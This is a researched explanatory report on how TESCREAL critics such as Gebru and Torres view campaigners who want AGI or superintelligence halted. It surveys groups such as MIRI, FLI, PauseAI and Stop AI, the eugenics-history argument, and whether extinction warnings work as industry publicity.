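# Do TESCREAL critics see safety advocates who want AGI stopped as allies or as part of the AGI project?

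## What is the TESCREAL critique, and who is asking for AGI to be stopped?

TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping schools of thought: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres coined it in 2023. They treat the seven as one bundle with a common history and argue that it explains much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would match or exceed people across most intellectual tasks. Definitions of AGI vary. Many current campaigns are about superintelligence (ASI), a hypothetical AI that would far exceed human ability in nearly every field.

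Gebru and Torres apply the critique to the AI safety movement as well as to the companies. The movement consists of the researchers, funders and campaigners who worry most about catastrophe or extinction from advanced AI, many of whom came to that worry through rationalism or effective altruism. Some now want AGI or superintelligence stopped. This puts the critics in an odd position, because people from a movement they place inside the AGI project are marching on the companies' offices to demand a halt. Here, "halt advocates" means these campaigners and others near the movement who make similar demands.

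### The seven ideologies and their critics

*The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay by Brennan on whether the label is informative, describes transhumanism as the belief that people should use technology to enhance themselves, for instance to live indefinitely or gain new senses such as echolocation. Extropians, who follow a related and strongly optimistic philosophy developed by Max More, expect science and rational thinking to keep improving the human condition and one day end ageing. Singularitarians expect machine intelligence to reach a point, the singularity, after which it advances too fast for anyone to foresee the result, and they hope to steer how that happens. Modern cosmists look forward to humans merging with machines and spreading through the universe. Rationalism here refers to a community that grew up around blogs such as LessWrong, whose members try to reason better by correcting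 for cognitive biases. Effective altruists use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Many of them are also longtermists, who believe that improving the far future, and the lives of the vast number of people who may live in it, is among the most important moral tasks today.

The TESCREAL movements' memberships overlap heavily, but whether the movements form a single ideology is disputed. The critics' claim is also more about ideas than individuals. Globaia, whose simplified definitions follow the critics' paper, cautions that many people who work on AI do not know how close they are to these ideologies, and that someone associated with one of them may not hold all of its views. So a halt advocate's ties to effective altruism, for example, are not enough to show what that person wants.

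Gebru comes from AI ethics, a field of research and advocacy concerned mainly with harms AI already causes, such as bias, surveillance and labour exploitation. She co-led Google's ethical-AI team until 2020, when she lost the job after refusing to take her name off a paper about large language models. According to TIME, she says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. She then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Torres studies the history and ethics of ideas about human extinction, which is also the safety movement's central subject.

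DAIR's *TESCREAL* page dates the word to 2023, a year before the journal First Monday published the paper that makes the full case. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres mentions how often Gebru used the word on social media, and traces AI "boosters" and "doomers" (informal and often hostile names for those who expect great benefit from advanced AI and those who expect disaster) to common origins in the bundle. The First Monday paper argues, according to the summary in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, that much of the motivation for AGI descends from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. Instead of AGI, Gebru and Torres recommend well-scoped systems, each built for a defined task so that engineers can specify and test it for that task. Jaiswal (2025) covers this recommendation in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of the paper.

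The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna often appear alongside Gebru and Torres. Bender, Gebru and others wrote the paper that led to Gebru's departure from Google, and Hanna is director of research at DAIR. Bender and Hanna's book, *The AI Con* (2025), criticizes AI hype and the harms it hides. Their arguments are related to the TESCREAL critique, but someone can believe that talk of superintelligence is hype without believing that cosmism and effective altruism share an ancestry in eugenics. In this report, "TESCREAL critics" therefore means only Gebru and Torres, and Bender and Hanna are considered allied critics.

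### What the halt advocates want

On 3 September 2026 the American senator Bernie Sanders announced legislation to permanently ban superintelligence and, in the same announcement, renewed his demand for a pause on advanced AI development, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The two demands differ in target and duration. People who say "stop AI" often conflate such demands, but the differences matter a lot to anyone who suspects the speaker of ultimately wanting AGI.

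A temporary halt lasts for a set time, a conditional halt lasts until stated conditions hold, however long that takes, and a permanent halt never ends. The table sorts the main groups by these terms, using wording they published in 2025 and 2026, except for one letter from 2023.

| Group | Founders and date | Demand | Kind of halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Eliezer Yudkowsky with Brian and Sabine Atkins, 2000 | A treaty led by the US and China against developing superintelligence | Conditional |
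| Future of Life Institute (FLI) | Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and three others, 2014 | 2023: a six-month pause on giant AI systems. 2025: a prohibition on superintelligence | Temporary in 2023, conditional in 2025 |
| PauseAI | Joep Meindertsma, 2023 | A pause on advanced general-purpose AI, secured by treaty | Conditional, and permanent if safety proves impossible |
| ControlAI | Offshoot of Connor Leahy's company Conjecture, 2023 | An international prohibition on superintelligence | Open-ended: the demand names no date or condition |
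| Stop AI | Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, 2024 | A ban on AGI, and destruction of existing general-purpose models | Permanent |
| Stop the AI Race | Michaël Trazzi (organiser), marches in 2026 | A public promise from each laboratory's chief executive to pause if all the others do | Conditional on the others; no end stated |

Between its two entries, FLI moved from asking for a pause to asking for a prohibition. In March 2023 Tegmark organised an open letter for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed. No laboratory paused, and six months later he told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the letter to stop the companies. The statement that FLI launched in October 2025 has no time limit. It calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in" (Future of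 Life Institute, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*). The statement is a single sentence and does not specify who would judge whether either condition is met. People who expect safe superintelligence in ten years and people who never expect it can both sign in good faith.

MIRI has made the most detailed demand. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would last until AI development can go ahead without the risks they list, including extinction. The treaty would limit the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), inspectors would have to approve and monitor any training run above 10²² FLOP, and nobody could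 train a model with more than 10²⁴. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took more than 10²⁵, so the treaty would ban training another model like it. Owners of more than 16 top-grade AI chips, or the equivalent, would have to move them into monitored facilities, and signatories would restrict research into more efficient training methods. As a last resort, the draft permits targeted cyber or military action against facilities where someone is developing artificial superintelligence.

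Few regulators have proposed anything as severe as MIRI's treaty. Yet MIRI's summary ends by describing what the treaty would allow time for, including research into "the safe design of superhuman minds". The word "premature" in the title is accurate, because the proposal leaves open the possibility of building such minds later.

PauseAI has a similar structure with a different emphasis. In its proposal of October 2024, PauseAI (2024) asked for a halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4 until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. The authors add that the alignment problem, roughly that of making an AI's goals match what its makers intend, may have no solution, and in that case nobody should ever train such systems. A version from the following February inserts the word "temporary" before "pause", though the condition for ending it stayed the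 same, so the halt is still conditional in the sense used here. In 2026 two of the group's members described the pause as "an instrument, not our end goal", the goal being to prevent catastrophe: da Rui and Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, say that they would back a better instrument if one appeared. (PauseAI US, under Holly Elmore, is a separate organisation with its own leadership and approach.)

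ControlAI lobbies legislators and does not hold demonstrations. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, its chief executive, Miotti, and his co-authors Amadori and Alfour report more than 300 meetings with lawmakers and 120 public supporters of its campaign statement. They guess that a yearly budget of $50 million would give them about a 10% chance of winning an international ban. They write that they campaign solely on extinction from superintelligence and do no work to raise awareness of other AI risks, because a vague dislike of AI would produce weak, unfocused policy. The campaign deliberately leaves out bias, surveillance and exploited workers, the subjects on which Gebru built her career.

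Stop AI's proposal, by contrast, calls on governments to ban AGI permanently, destroy every general-purpose model at or above the level of GPT-4 and disband the companies that exist to make them. It also lists many present harms to outlaw, including mass surveillance, AI-generated images and text, biased insurance decisions, and the use of AI tools in any profession whose members vote against them. Some of its details are careless. The proposal would eventually limit the training of any neural network to 10¹² FLOP, and it justifies this by comparison with IBM's Watson computer, which confuses a total amount of computation with a speed. A current phone can perform that many operations in about a second, so the limit would rule out nearly every neural network in use. The group's aim is still clear, and it had not softened by February 2026, when UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) described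 it as a permanent and binding international ban. Accounts of the group's origin differ slightly. A July 2025 press release lists Derek Allen as a third co-founder.

Stop the AI Race, the newest campaign, does not fit the three terms well. Michaël Trazzi announced marches in San Francisco for 21 March and 11 July 2026, and one reason he gave for the first was that Anthropic had removed a commitment to pause from its safety policy. The writer Robin Sloan joined the July march. Sloan (2026), *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, describes the demand that every major laboratory's chief executive publicly commit to pausing "if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same". This is a condition for starting a halt, whereas the other groups set conditions for ending one, which the marchers' demand does not include. SFist (2026) noted before the first march that the organisers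 had not said what they wanted anyone to accomplish during the pause. Trazzi later made a less hedged demand in Trazzi (2026), *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, where he announced a march for 17 September to ask the city of San Francisco to declare an emergency and enforce a pause itself.

Sloan admired the demand because the companies could conceivably meet it. He quoted a statement that comes close to doing so, in which the Anthropic Institute says Anthropic expects that it would also slow down or temporarily pause if systems existed to verify that others had stopped. A sympathiser can read this as progress, but a sceptic can answer that the promise commits the company to very little, because it depends on every competitor and on verification that does not exist yet.

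### Convert, part of the project, or tactical ally

A critic might see a halt advocate as a convert who has left the TESCREAL bundle and no longer wants what it promised. Or the critic might see the advocate as still part of the AGI project, wanting the same outcome but more slowly and safely, and perhaps even making the product sound more powerful by warning about it. The advocate might also be a tactical ally, whose demand the critic supports while rejecting the reasons for it. The same person can be both a tactical ally and part of the AGI project, and the answer may differ between MIRI and Stop AI.

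The first evidence is each group's stated aims. A convert should be willing to say that nobody ought to build AGI even if it could be made safe. Most of the groups in the table do not go that far. When Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* appeared in November 2025, a commenter objected that PauseAI is not anti-AI and quoted its FAQ, which describes most members as "techno-optimists". (Transformer is close to the safety movement. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, and FLI funds its publisher.) Stop AI comes nearer to the convert's position because it believes that human thought should always remain at the forefront of intelligence. But its main argument for stopping AGI permanently is that nobody can prove AGI will stay safe forever, which is an argument about safety.

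For the same reason, the length of the halt someone wants is weaker evidence than it looks about whether they have given up longtermism. A longtermist who thought the control problem could not be solved would have good reason to want a permanent ban, because it would protect the far future. Wanting only a short pause is stronger evidence that someone is still a longtermist than wanting a long one is that they have changed their mind.

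A critic who judges MIRI by its effects on the industry rather than its aims might back its treaty, which would end the training of frontier models if governments adopted it, whatever MIRI hopes to see built afterwards. Governments have not adopted it, so for now the campaign's effect depends on its warnings, which might frighten investors and legislators or might impress them. Evidence for either effect has to come from what companies and governments did after hearing the warnings.

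Conduct also matters, including who marches with whom, who signs what, and who defends or attacks whom in public. Torres has supported Stop AI, for instance, while PauseAI US says it does not work with that group. Da Rui and Fournes write that they are wary of the "anti-AI space" and its tone, and will not ally with anyone they expect to foster violence. The July march was more mixed. Trazzi quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, a leading rationalist, who estimated that about half the participants came from "our conspiracy" and half from the kind of groups that oppose data centres. Alexander thought it basically had to work that way.

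## Why does the critique place AI safety inside the AGI project?

In their April 2024 First Monday paper, Gebru and Torres argue that AGI can't be tested for safety the way engineers test a system with a specific application, because there is no agreed description of AGI. Yet many organisations treat building it as a goal that needs no defence, and many researchers say they are working towards "safe AGI". Gebru and Torres look for the reason in the history of the TESCREAL ideologies, and Torres says in Truthdig that longtermists pioneered the field of AI safety.

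This history can support the claim that AI safety and the AGI race share origins, or the stronger claim that worries about safety helped cause the race. Neither claim establishes whether a particular safety advocate supports the race today.

### From eugenics to AGI

According to Jaiswal's summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the paper divides modern eugenics into two waves. The first began with Francis Galton's work after Darwin and declined in the 1970s. Its followers wanted to improve the "human stock" by influencing who had children. What they called positive eugenics meant spreading traits they valued, and negative eugenics meant preventing people they considered unfit from passing on their genes. The second wave began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering and biotechnology made it possible, at least in theory, to "improve" people within a single generation.

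Transhumanism links eugenics to AGI. The evolutionary biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in 1957, according to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), and he was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Torres (2026), in *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, calls transhumanism "eugenics on steroids". Twentieth-century eugenicists wanted to perfect the human species, whereas transhumanists want to go beyond it by creating posthumans, biological or digital successors with greatly changed abilities.

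A movement's origins are weak evidence of what it is like now. Statisticians still use correlation and regression, which Galton developed, without sharing his politics. Gebru and Torres therefore also argue, in the abstract that DAIR reproduces, that racism, ableism and other attitudes of the old eugenicists remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. Torres gave examples in Truthdig. The philosopher Nick Bostrom once sent the Extropians' mailing list a racist message about intelligence, and later apologised for a slur in it but, according to Torres, did not withdraw the claim. Bostrom also listed the possibility that less intellectually talented people would have more children as a risk to humanity's future. A former effective altruist reported in Vox that leaders of effective altruism had tried out a scoring system that took points off members with an IQ below 120. These examples are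 damaging, but each is about a leading figure or a small group of leaders, so they don't show how common such views are among the people who now campaign to stop AGI.

The same few people were also active in several of the TESCREAL movements. Yudkowsky and the inventor Ray Kurzweil were both active Extropians, as Torres recounts, and Yudkowsky went on to found rationalism. His Singularity Institute, now MIRI, hired Ben Goertzel, who founded modern cosmism and popularised the term "AGI". Goertzel got the term from Shane Legg, a former employee who went on to co-found DeepMind. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Toby Ord wrote a defence of transhumanism with Bostrom before co-founding effective altruism. MIRI, which was involved early in the race to build AGI, is now prominent in the campaign to end it and wants a treaty against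 superintelligence.

This is hard to dispute as evidence of shared origins, but it is weaker evidence of shared belief. Around 2000, very few people took superintelligence seriously, and those who did were likely to meet, hire one another and fall out, whether or not they agreed about what to do.

What they did share, according to the critics, was a picture of the future with two possible endings. A machine powerful enough to abolish disease and settle the galaxy would also be powerful enough to kill everyone. Torres writes in Truthdig that as AGI seemed to come closer, some of the people hoping for the good ending began to fear the bad one. For longtermists the hope also determines how large the fear should be, and a calculation of Bostrom's that Torres quotes makes this clear. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the future could contain 10⁵² digital lives, which gives an expected 10⁵⁰. Reducing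 the risk of losing that future by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰, is then worth 10³⁰ lives. (Bostrom's own figure is a hundred billion times a billion lives, which is only 10²⁰, but the moral is the same.)

By the same arithmetic, a longtermist could accept a hundred-year halt. Torres also mentions a longtermist estimate that humanity could last for at least 10⁴⁰ years if it spreads into space. The halt would use up about 10⁻³⁸ of that time. If every year of the future matters about equally, and the halt reduced the risk by Bostrom's tiny amount, the expected gain would be about a billion billion times the loss.

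### Did safety worries help to start the race?

The claim that worries about safety helped cause the AGI race needs separate evidence for each company, and the evidence is best for Anthropic. Religion News Service reports that Anthropic's founders, many of whom had ties to effective altruism, left OpenAI because they thought it did not care enough about safety, and that they started Anthropic with money from backers close to the movement. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), joined the company last year and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Torres told the reporter that Anthropic is "essentially an EA company". Even if that description is wrong, Anthropic probably would not exist if its founders had not been worried about safety, and it is now one of the main competitors in the race.

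Much of the case about OpenAI rests on statements by its chief executive, Sam Altman, who has credited Yudkowsky as the person who "got many of us interested in AGI" and as "critical in the decision" to start the company. Yudkowsky wants Altman's research shut down, so Altman may have enjoyed giving him credit, but he was in a position to know. Elon Musk, another founder, warned that with AI "we are summoning the demon".

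The evidence about DeepMind is more about contacts and money. Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel founded a conference called the Singularity Summit. Torres writes that the conference enabled DeepMind to get its initial funding from Thiel. Jaan Tallinn, one of FLI's founders, was another early investor. These connections make it likely that people worried about AGI helped DeepMind get started. They do not show that this worry motivated DeepMind's founders, or that the founders could not have found the money elsewhere.

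Others explain the AGI race as a whole differently. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, gives a more commercial explanation, in which companies like OpenAI seized on the term AGI in the 2010s and later made it "central to their marketing efforts". Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL account is highly polemical and "ignores many other strands in the history of AI". One such strand goes back at least to 1955, when computer scientists proposed building machines with human-like intelligence, decades before there were any Extropians.

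Torres says that building AGI was "initially about utopia rather than profit" and that profit became a significant driver too (quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Coffee Break*, 2025). Torres has challenged Lazar to explain the AGI race exhaustively without mentioning all seven ideologies, and says it cannot be done. I think asking for an exhaustive explanation makes the challenge too easy for Torres to win, because such an explanation would have to include even minor influences.

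An exhaustive explanation has to include everything that played any part, even graphics chips and advertising revenue, so having to include cosmism does not show that it mattered much. The causal claim is convincing for Anthropic and plausible for the early years of the other two companies. It is weaker for today's spending, most of which would probably continue if every longtermist in the industry resigned.

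People can also want to stop something they helped cause. The physicist Leo Szilard drafted the letter that alerted President Roosevelt to the possibility of an atomic bomb, and he spent much of his later life campaigning for arms control. If Altman is right about Yudkowsky's influence, that is a reason to hold Yudkowsky partly responsible for OpenAI, but it isn't evidence that he supports OpenAI now.

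### A quarrel within one family

Torres has made the critics' most direct remarks about people who want AGI slowed or stopped. The abstract of the First Monday paper does not mention such people, and where it discusses safety, it criticizes researchers trying to build "safe AGI". This is partly because there was hardly a movement to halt AGI when Gebru and Torres were writing. They began working together in late 2022 and had a draft in 2023, the year PauseAI started. Stop AI did not exist until the year the paper came out.

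In a June 2023 Truthdig article, Torres discussed the early calls for a pause and placed the "TESCREAL community" on a spectrum, with "AI doomers" such as Yudkowsky at one end and "AI accelerationists" such as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen at the other. Torres wrote that FLI, one of the moderates in between, "merely calls for a six-month 'pause'". Torres granted that the two ends seem to have little in common, but wrote that "the backdrop to the entire debate is the TESCREAL worldview". On this reading, a call for a pause is a position within the movement about how to reach a future that everyone in the debate wants.

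Torres also includes effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in the TESCREAL bundle. This philosophy took off in 2023 and favours fast, unregulated AI development. Torres includes it although it has no letter in the acronym and its followers mock effective altruists for their caution. In an article that DAIR quotes, Torres says the two movements' "respective visions of the future are more or less identical". Torres told Religion News Service that they differ about timing, because many effective altruists think society is not ready for superintelligence and accelerationists think it is. Torres compared this to a family dispute, which "can be vicious", but said the family members "share most everything else".

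By 2026 Torres was drawing the comparison more strongly, describing the worldviews of Yudkowsky and Guillaume Verdon, a leading accelerationist, as "identical twins". The one significant difference, according to Torres, is that Yudkowsky wants superintelligence to adopt human values. Torres writes that Yudkowsky "also wants to build ASI asap", but only after researchers have solved alignment. Whether this is a fair account of Yudkowsky's views is a separate matter. Torres illustrates the comparison with a six-by-four-foot map of ideologies that places the TESCREAL movements almost on top of one another, and Gebru and Torres more than five feet away.

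The critics group people by what they hope the far future will look like. If they grouped people by what they want governments to do about AGI next year, Verdon would be at one extreme, wanting faster development, and Yudkowsky would be much closer to Gebru than to Verdon. Both groupings are valid. The critics' version shows who shares an ideology, but finding people who might vote for the same law requires grouping them by policy.

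Ozy Brennan, a member of the rationalist community, thinks the family reading also misses a disagreement about what AI is. Brennan told Religion News Service that Andreessen expects AI to change the world roughly as the internet did, while many safety advocates expect it to be able to kill everyone or make people immortal. Brennan accepts some family resemblance, comparing it to the way Lutherans most dislike a different kind of Lutheran. But the difference doesn't seem small, since Brennan also describes going to parties where "half of the party thinks that the other half is driving humanity extinct".

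Not every critic accuses safety advocates of bad faith. Ethan Zuckerman, who uses the term TESCREAL critically in Prospect, accepts that doomers and accelerationists sincerely believe what they say, but he worries about the attention they take up. He argues that if principles of justice and representation governed the conversation, people would pay more attention to whom AI systems include and exclude. This criticism could apply even to someone who sincerely wants AGI stopped.

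### Who counts as a TESCREAList?

Brennan's original objection was that Torres acts as though everyone who holds one of the beliefs holds all the others. Brennan writes that it is not unusual for an effective altruist to find the arguments for worrying about advanced AI convincing without accepting transhumanism or extropianism. Brennan also thinks Torres too rarely distinguishes what people believe from what they assume for the sake of a conversation. The distinction matters because the community enjoys strange thought experiments, and someone may spend an evening discussing the ethics of a trillion simulated minds without expecting or wanting them to exist.

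Torres replies that the critics have always treated the seven ideologies as distinct, and that some effective altruists do not count as TESCREALists at all. But the 2023 article first defines a TESCREAList as someone who "endorses most or all of this bundle", and later as "anyone who's linked to more than one of these ideologies". The second definition is much broader. It would include a campaigner who learned about AI risk on LessWrong and gives money through an effective altruist charity, because they have links to two of the ideologies, even if they were appalled by the idea of replacing humans with digital minds.

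Gebru seems to have used something like the looser test in May 2023, after the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote about "rogue AI". She tweeted that he had decided to "FULLY align himself" with the TESCREAL bundle and noted that he had prominently cited people like Bostrom (People of Color in Tech, 2023). But citing people about a danger is weak evidence that Bengio wants the future they hope for.

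Torres's 2026 article sets a stricter test. To be a TESCREAList, someone must hold a "posthuman eschatology", which Torres defines as the belief that we ought to create one or more posthuman species. Torres adds that Gebru may interpret the term differently. The change is important for halt advocates because it places someone who came to AI safety through LessWrong but never wants a successor species outside the movement, regardless of their friends and funders.

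Torres does not apply the test to the halt campaigns. The article opens with an imaginary Silicon Valley party whose guests stand for seventeen real people, all of whom want some kind of superintelligence. Yudkowsky is among them, but nobody from PauseAI, ControlAI or Stop AI is. Torres chose the guests to illustrate the worldview, so they cannot show how common it is. Torres also says that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist. One commenter replied that the figure was probably below 20% even among employees of technology companies, but neither cites a survey.

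In *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, James Hughes and Eli Sennesh object more harshly, arguing that the critics work from a conspiracy framework. They say the critics imagine a network of Silicon Valley elites, companies, universities and nonprofits with toxic beliefs, then try to link it to eugenics, racism and right-wing politics. Torres calls the suggestion "risible" and replies that TESCREAL is a descriptive claim about which ideologies produced Silicon Valley's worldview, and that the evidence for it is overwhelming. Torres also points out that Hughes and Sennesh wrote before the critics had published anything on the subject, and relied on a few social media posts.

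Torres has the stronger argument in this exchange. The critics do not allege a secret plot, and most of the links they describe are public, often because the people involved wrote about them. The worry about drawing conclusions from those links remains. *Against TESCREALISM*, a Substack essay, objects to criticizing something for belonging to a set that contains many bad things, because anyone can make up a set that discredits whatever they like. The TESCREAL set is not made up, since its members share many people and institutions, but people in a real network can still want opposite things.

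Torres's habit of attributing disagreements to the "narcissism of small differences" does not help here, because almost any dispute could be explained away like that, including one about whether anybody should ever build AGI. The posthuman test is more useful because it depends on a specific belief, which a halt advocate may not hold.

### The case for well-scoped systems

The paper's recommendation of well-scoped systems does not depend on its argument about eugenics. For example, the makers of a program that looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays can specify which patients and machines it is for and how many missed cases would be too many, and a hospital can check all this before using it. OpenAI's charter, as quoted in Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable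 work". This definition does not list tasks, users or conditions of use, so a tester would not know what to test or when testing was complete.

Companies do test general-purpose models by trying them on many tasks, including dangerous ones. Such tests can reveal dangers, but they cannot rule out danger in uses nobody thought to try, which is the critics' point. The same reasoning counts against today's chatbots, which have no single defined use either. It therefore goes further than most halt advocates, who would leave existing models alone.

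If Gebru and Torres are right that nobody can properly test a system with no defined use, a conditional halt would never end, because scientists could never have good grounds for the consensus on safety that FLI's 2025 statement requires. On this point, the critics are more pessimistic than MIRI.

Some halt advocates recommend something similar. In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, another of FLI's founders, proposes that society prevent "uncontrollable AGI and superintelligence" while building many other forms of AI. He calls these "Tool AI" and argues that they could provide almost everything people want from AGI. Gebru and Torres could support much of that programme, but for a different reason. Aguirre's word "uncontrollable" leaves room for an AGI that someone learns to control, whereas Gebru and Torres object that nobody has said what the system is for, which better control would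 not resolve.

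## Do warnings of extinction serve the companies they warn about?

Apart from their case for well-scoped systems, the critics object to the extinction warnings themselves, which they regard as free publicity for AI companies. Bender made this point in a 2023 thread, quoted in The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, writing that if AI could take over the world, "it must be something amazing". She and Gebru objected to that year's pause letter partly on the same grounds.

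By autumn 2026 the warnings were reaching far more people. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay saying that AI companies were moving dangerously fast, and several of his rivals agreed. In interviews that autumn, Gebru and Bender treated these warnings as no different from the earlier ones.

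"Publicity" covers several effects that can occur separately. A warning can make a product look powerful, attract money and recruits, shift blame from a company to its machines, and take attention away from present harms that deserve it. Who gives the warning also matters, since Amodei sells the technology he warns about and PauseAI has nothing to sell.

### Does fear sell AI?

According to Guillaud's (2025) French summary of *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna call "artificial intelligence" a marketing term because it covers many unrelated technologies and encourages buyers to think that a program resembles a person. They point out that nobody sells calculators as AI, even though calculators are much better than people at arithmetic. They accept that some well-tested applications, such as spell-checkers, are useful, but argue that hype exists to sell products and works by frightening people as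 well as by making promises.

Bender applied this to doomers in November 2026, when El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026) asked whether apocalyptic warnings were an economic strategy. She said they were. In her view, people who say AI will kill everyone and people who say it will solve every problem tell the same story, in which AI is inevitable, imminent and all-powerful. She thinks this story leads the public to believe that the companies have a supertechnology and that people need to buy it soon.

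Bender's complaint fits an executive's warning better than a campaigner's. Campaigners for a halt don't think superintelligence is inevitable, or they would have no reason to march against it. They need people to believe that it may come soon and be extremely powerful, so they can hardly avoid adding to the impression Bender complains about, although they also tell those people not to buy the companies' products.

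Fear may not help sales, even when an executive spreads it. A company wants customers to think its product is both powerful and obedient, and a warning that AI may escape control makes the product seem more powerful but less obedient. A bank that wants software to handle its customers' accounts probably cares more about obedience. Gebru thinks the companies are hiding their products' weakness on this point. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she says that Musk, Altman and Amodei market their systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when they should be discussing "faulty, unreliable systems".

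Gebru gave a fuller account to Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*. She recalled asking Musk in 2015 why he worried about AI rather than climate change, and he answered that climate change would not kill every single human but AI could. She said men like him write a letter about it every few years, citing FLI's letters of 2015 and 2023. She hears in them a coded message that AI will bring utopia if the good guys control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does.

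That description fits how several laboratories began. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby, in Persuasion's *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, says that each set out to be safer than the last. It also fits Musk, who signed the 2023 letter and announced his own AI company four months later. It doesn't fit MIRI's treaty, which would stop everyone from building superintelligence, including anyone MIRI admires. FLI is harder to place because the billionaires Gebru has in mind include its co-founder Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, but the prohibition FLI now asks for has no exception for well-intentioned developers.

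Part of Gebru's argument is hard to test. She told Duran that OpenAI and Anthropic had intensified their rhetoric because they were preparing to sell shares to the public and wanted defence contracts. She then said they were using the same rhetoric as an excuse not to sell shares. Both could be true, since a company may want both to look powerful and to have a respectable reason for a delay. But if the warnings serve the companies whether or not they sell shares, neither decision can count as evidence against her.

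In his farewell column for The New York Times, which appeared in Spanish as Infobae's *El mundo está hablando de los peligros de la IA* (2026), the journalist Kevin Roose rejected the idea that the executives had planned their warnings together. He argued that many of them had worried about AI for years before they had products to sell or companies to run. This is a good reply to the claim that the companies invented the danger for marketing. It is a weaker reply to Bender, because a sincere belief can still be good for business, and a company can choose how loudly to express it.

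Another of Bender's complaints bears more directly on halt advocates. In October 2026 Prospect quoted her lamenting "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". On this account, journalists believe whatever industry insiders tell them, whether hopeful or terrifying, and put everyone else in what she calls the "sceptics box". Prospect's example is a BBC interview in which the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called it "not unreasonable" to put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years above 10%. The presenter said only "Wow. Oh my god."

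Campaigners for a halt depend heavily on this kind of testimony. According to NTN24's *Presentaré una legislación para prohibir la superinteligencia*, Sanders agreed with Coxon's post and said he would soon introduce a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, because the people developing the technology admit it could threaten humanity's future. In legal terms, this is an admission against interest, and it is sensible to use it against a company, but doing so also teaches the public to treat company insiders as the experts.

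Something similar happened in November, after Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, posted that "superintelligence is arriving" and might one day be a thousand times smarter than people. His post is a clear example of what Bender describes. But Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by demanding a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Ansari seems to have believed Wang about the technology's power and concluded that Congress should forbid it.

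Gebru dislikes this effect too. MDZ's *El discurso apocalíptico de la IA es una cortina de humo*, an Argentine report of remarks she made in September, says she accuses OpenAI of using difficult mathematical results to impress ordinary people with a superintelligence that doesn't exist. Politicians then act on the press releases without consulting mathematicians, and the time between a technical announcement and a bill from Sanders is shrinking. On this view, Sanders's halt proposal, the best known in Congress, is partly a product of hype, though the proposal hardly helps OpenAI.

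### Money and recruits

Investors may respond to fear differently from customers, because they are betting on what AI will become, not on whether today's version is reliable. Thomas Dekeyser, who has written a history of people refusing machines, made this point in NPR's *Could AI kill us all?* (2026). He said that talk of existential risk from inside Anthropic or OpenAI underscores the idea that AI is "this ultrapowerful thing that will revolutionize everything", which helps companies looking for immense investment. The computer scientist Cal Newport calls the practice "doom trolling".

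The timing makes it believable that the warnings serve the companies. In September, The Nation expected Anthropic to go public in October at a valuation of around $2 trillion and OpenAI to follow the next year at about $1 trillion. But it also observed that it isn't clear the executives' dark remarks helped attract investors, even if they don't seem to have put them off. The companies were making technical progress in the same years, and that would have attracted investors without any warnings. The critics neither compare similar companies that warned to different degrees nor ask investors what changed their minds, so they can't separate the effect of the warnings from that of the progress.

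The evidence that warnings helped the companies is better for the years when almost nobody had heard of AGI. In a 2023 post, Altman credited Yudkowsky with getting people interested in AGI and wrote that he had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Transformer's *Book Review*, which is sympathetic to Yudkowsky's cause, quotes the remark and largely agrees, saying that his warnings proved "not just alarming, but intoxicating". Greg Brockman avidly read Yudkowsky's work before co-founding OpenAI, and Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel, their first major backer.

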